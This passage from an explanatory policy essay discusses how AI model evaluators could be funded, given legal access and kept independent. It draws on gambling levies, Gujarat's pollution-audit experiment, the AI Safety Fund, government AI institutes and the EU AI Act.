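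GambleAware announced in 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026 because public bodies were taking over its work. Some charities that relied on its grants worried about gaps in treatment during the handover. It is too early to tell whether the levy has reduced gambling harm or led to more critical research.

Under the levy, this work still depends on the British government, which collects about £3.6 billion a year in gambling taxes and so also gains when people gamble more. The levy's income depends on gamblers' losses too. If prevention programmes cut those losses by 10%, the levy would raise about £10 million less.

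An AI levy would have the same weakness. Suppose AI companies with combined sales of $200 billion a year paid 0.1% of that, or $200 million, into a fund for evaluators. If sales halved, the fund's income would halve too, as donations from shareholders might in a crash. If the levy were based on average sales over five years, income would fall only to $180 million in the first year. The levy's main advantage over donations is that no company could reduce its payment because it disliked a report. German works councils have similar protection because the law requires employers to pay their costs.

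New York could collect a levy without inventing a new system. The state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already gets most of its budget from charges on the banks and insurers it regulates.

### Who controls the money and tests in AI?

None of the main arrangements in AI combines the protections that Duflo and colleagues tested:

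| | Who pays? | Who chooses the evaluators or projects? | Who checks the work? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | A central fund | Researchers, at random | Separate engineers repeat 20% of readings | The state regulator |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | The companies' own association | No routine repeat tests | The donors |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The institute | No routine repeat tests | Ministers |
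| European AI Office | The EU budget | The Office | Courts can review its decisions | EU lawmakers |

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided the first $10 million or so, together with philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The fund pays outside researchers to study AI risks and how to test for them. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, but Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum took over.

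Pooling money in the AI Safety Fund makes it harder for one company to punish a researcher. But the companies' association now helps decide which researchers and subjects get funded, which could produce a selection effect even if every grant comes without conditions. At the Health Effects Institute, by contrast, sponsors do not help choose the studies, and half the core funding is public. The AI Safety Fund is also small. Its first $10 million is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

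### Can governments do the testing themselves?

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, having initially committed £100 million to the taskforce that preceded it. The institute employs its own researchers, so no company can threaten their pay. But no law requires companies to let it test their models before release. At a summit in November 2023, several companies promised early access, but Politico reported the following April that most had not provided it. Companies have since given the institute much more access, but it still depends on their cooperation, as METR does.

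Governments also want things from AI companies. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for helping Britain's AI industry grow. In February 2025 the department renamed it the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. An embarrassing report on Anthropic could therefore cause trouble for the institute's own department, though this doesn't show that the institute went easy on the company.

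The American equivalent shows how quickly politicians can change a public body's purpose. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. The center still works on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The people who run it know that their jobs depend on an administration with strong views about regulation, although the new name alone doesn't make them less honest.

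A public institute can resist some political pressure if it has a budget fixed for several years, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and the right to publish without their approval. None of these would guarantee it access to a company's models.

### A legal right to look

The European Union's AI Act does give regulators that right. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents don't show whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts independent of AI companies. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

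This gives the AI Office a power that METR lacked at OpenAI. METR still doesn't have that power, because the Office decides when to investigate and whom to appoint. The Office also needs people who can do the work, and in 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Office may have less power over a model that a company uses only internally.

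Companies keep more control under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators. They can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days.

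Even a legal right to information doesn't ensure that the information is complete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a programme in which Facebook shared data with academics, who waited almost two years for it. After several papers had come out, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings Facebook had identified. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but nobody outside the company could check the data against another source.

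Companies can also change their behavior while someone measures it. While Meta was collaborating on studies of the 2020 US election, it took 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms. The researchers did not disclose these measures when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Gujarat's plants could have done something similar, since they knew when their auditors were coming. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to make unannounced checks and to compare the model it tested with the one the company uses.

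### Should evaluators need a licence?

American proposals differ on whether the government should approve evaluators. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm the models caused. The same year, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme run by the Department of Energy itself. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web.

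A licence could keep out evaluators who lack the necessary skills or have a financial interest in the company they test. It would also let a government silence an evaluator it disliked, and expensive requirements could leave the work to a few large firms. But the main lesson from Gujarat is that a licence isn't enough. The auditors who falsified their readings all had certificates from the state, which could revoke them.

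SB 813 could have created a similar problem. If a certificate protects a company in court, the company has a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's approval, but only after discovering that the certifier was too lenient. Letting the state choose the certifier would remove much of the temptation.

### Could AI evaluators be assigned at random?

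Random assignment is harder with few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Suppose only five organisations can properly test whether a model helps with biological weapons. If one advises the model's developer, another sells the developer software and two have staff married to its employees, only one has no conflict of interest, so the developer knows in advance who will test its model.

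With so few evaluations, someone would also have to repeat more of them. If a dishonest auditor falsifies ten readings, and each has a separate 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that none of them gets checked is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or 11%. For an AI evaluator that produces two false reports a year, it is 0.8², or 64%. A second team should therefore probably repeat at least part of every important evaluation, which is affordable when companies release only a few major models a year.

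Paying for accuracy would be harder. A pollution reading can be compared with one taken two weeks later, but a model's score depends on how long the testers spend and which software they give it. METR thought OpenAI's o3 would have scored higher with more effort from the testers. A second team that finds a dangerous ability the first team missed may just have had more time, so a bonus should depend on whether the first team followed its stated methods and reported those methods' limits.

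Public institutes could run the repeat tests. In Gujarat, the engineers who checked the auditors came from colleges that never audited those plants, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work. Britain's AI Security Institute could check private evaluators in the same way if it had a legal right to access the models.

Better pay might also bring in more evaluators. When Gujarat's central fund offered a fee that covered the cost of honest work, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed. But Gujarat already had plenty of people who could take a water sample. Training someone to test a frontier AI model takes much longer, and AI companies can offer that person a much higher salary.
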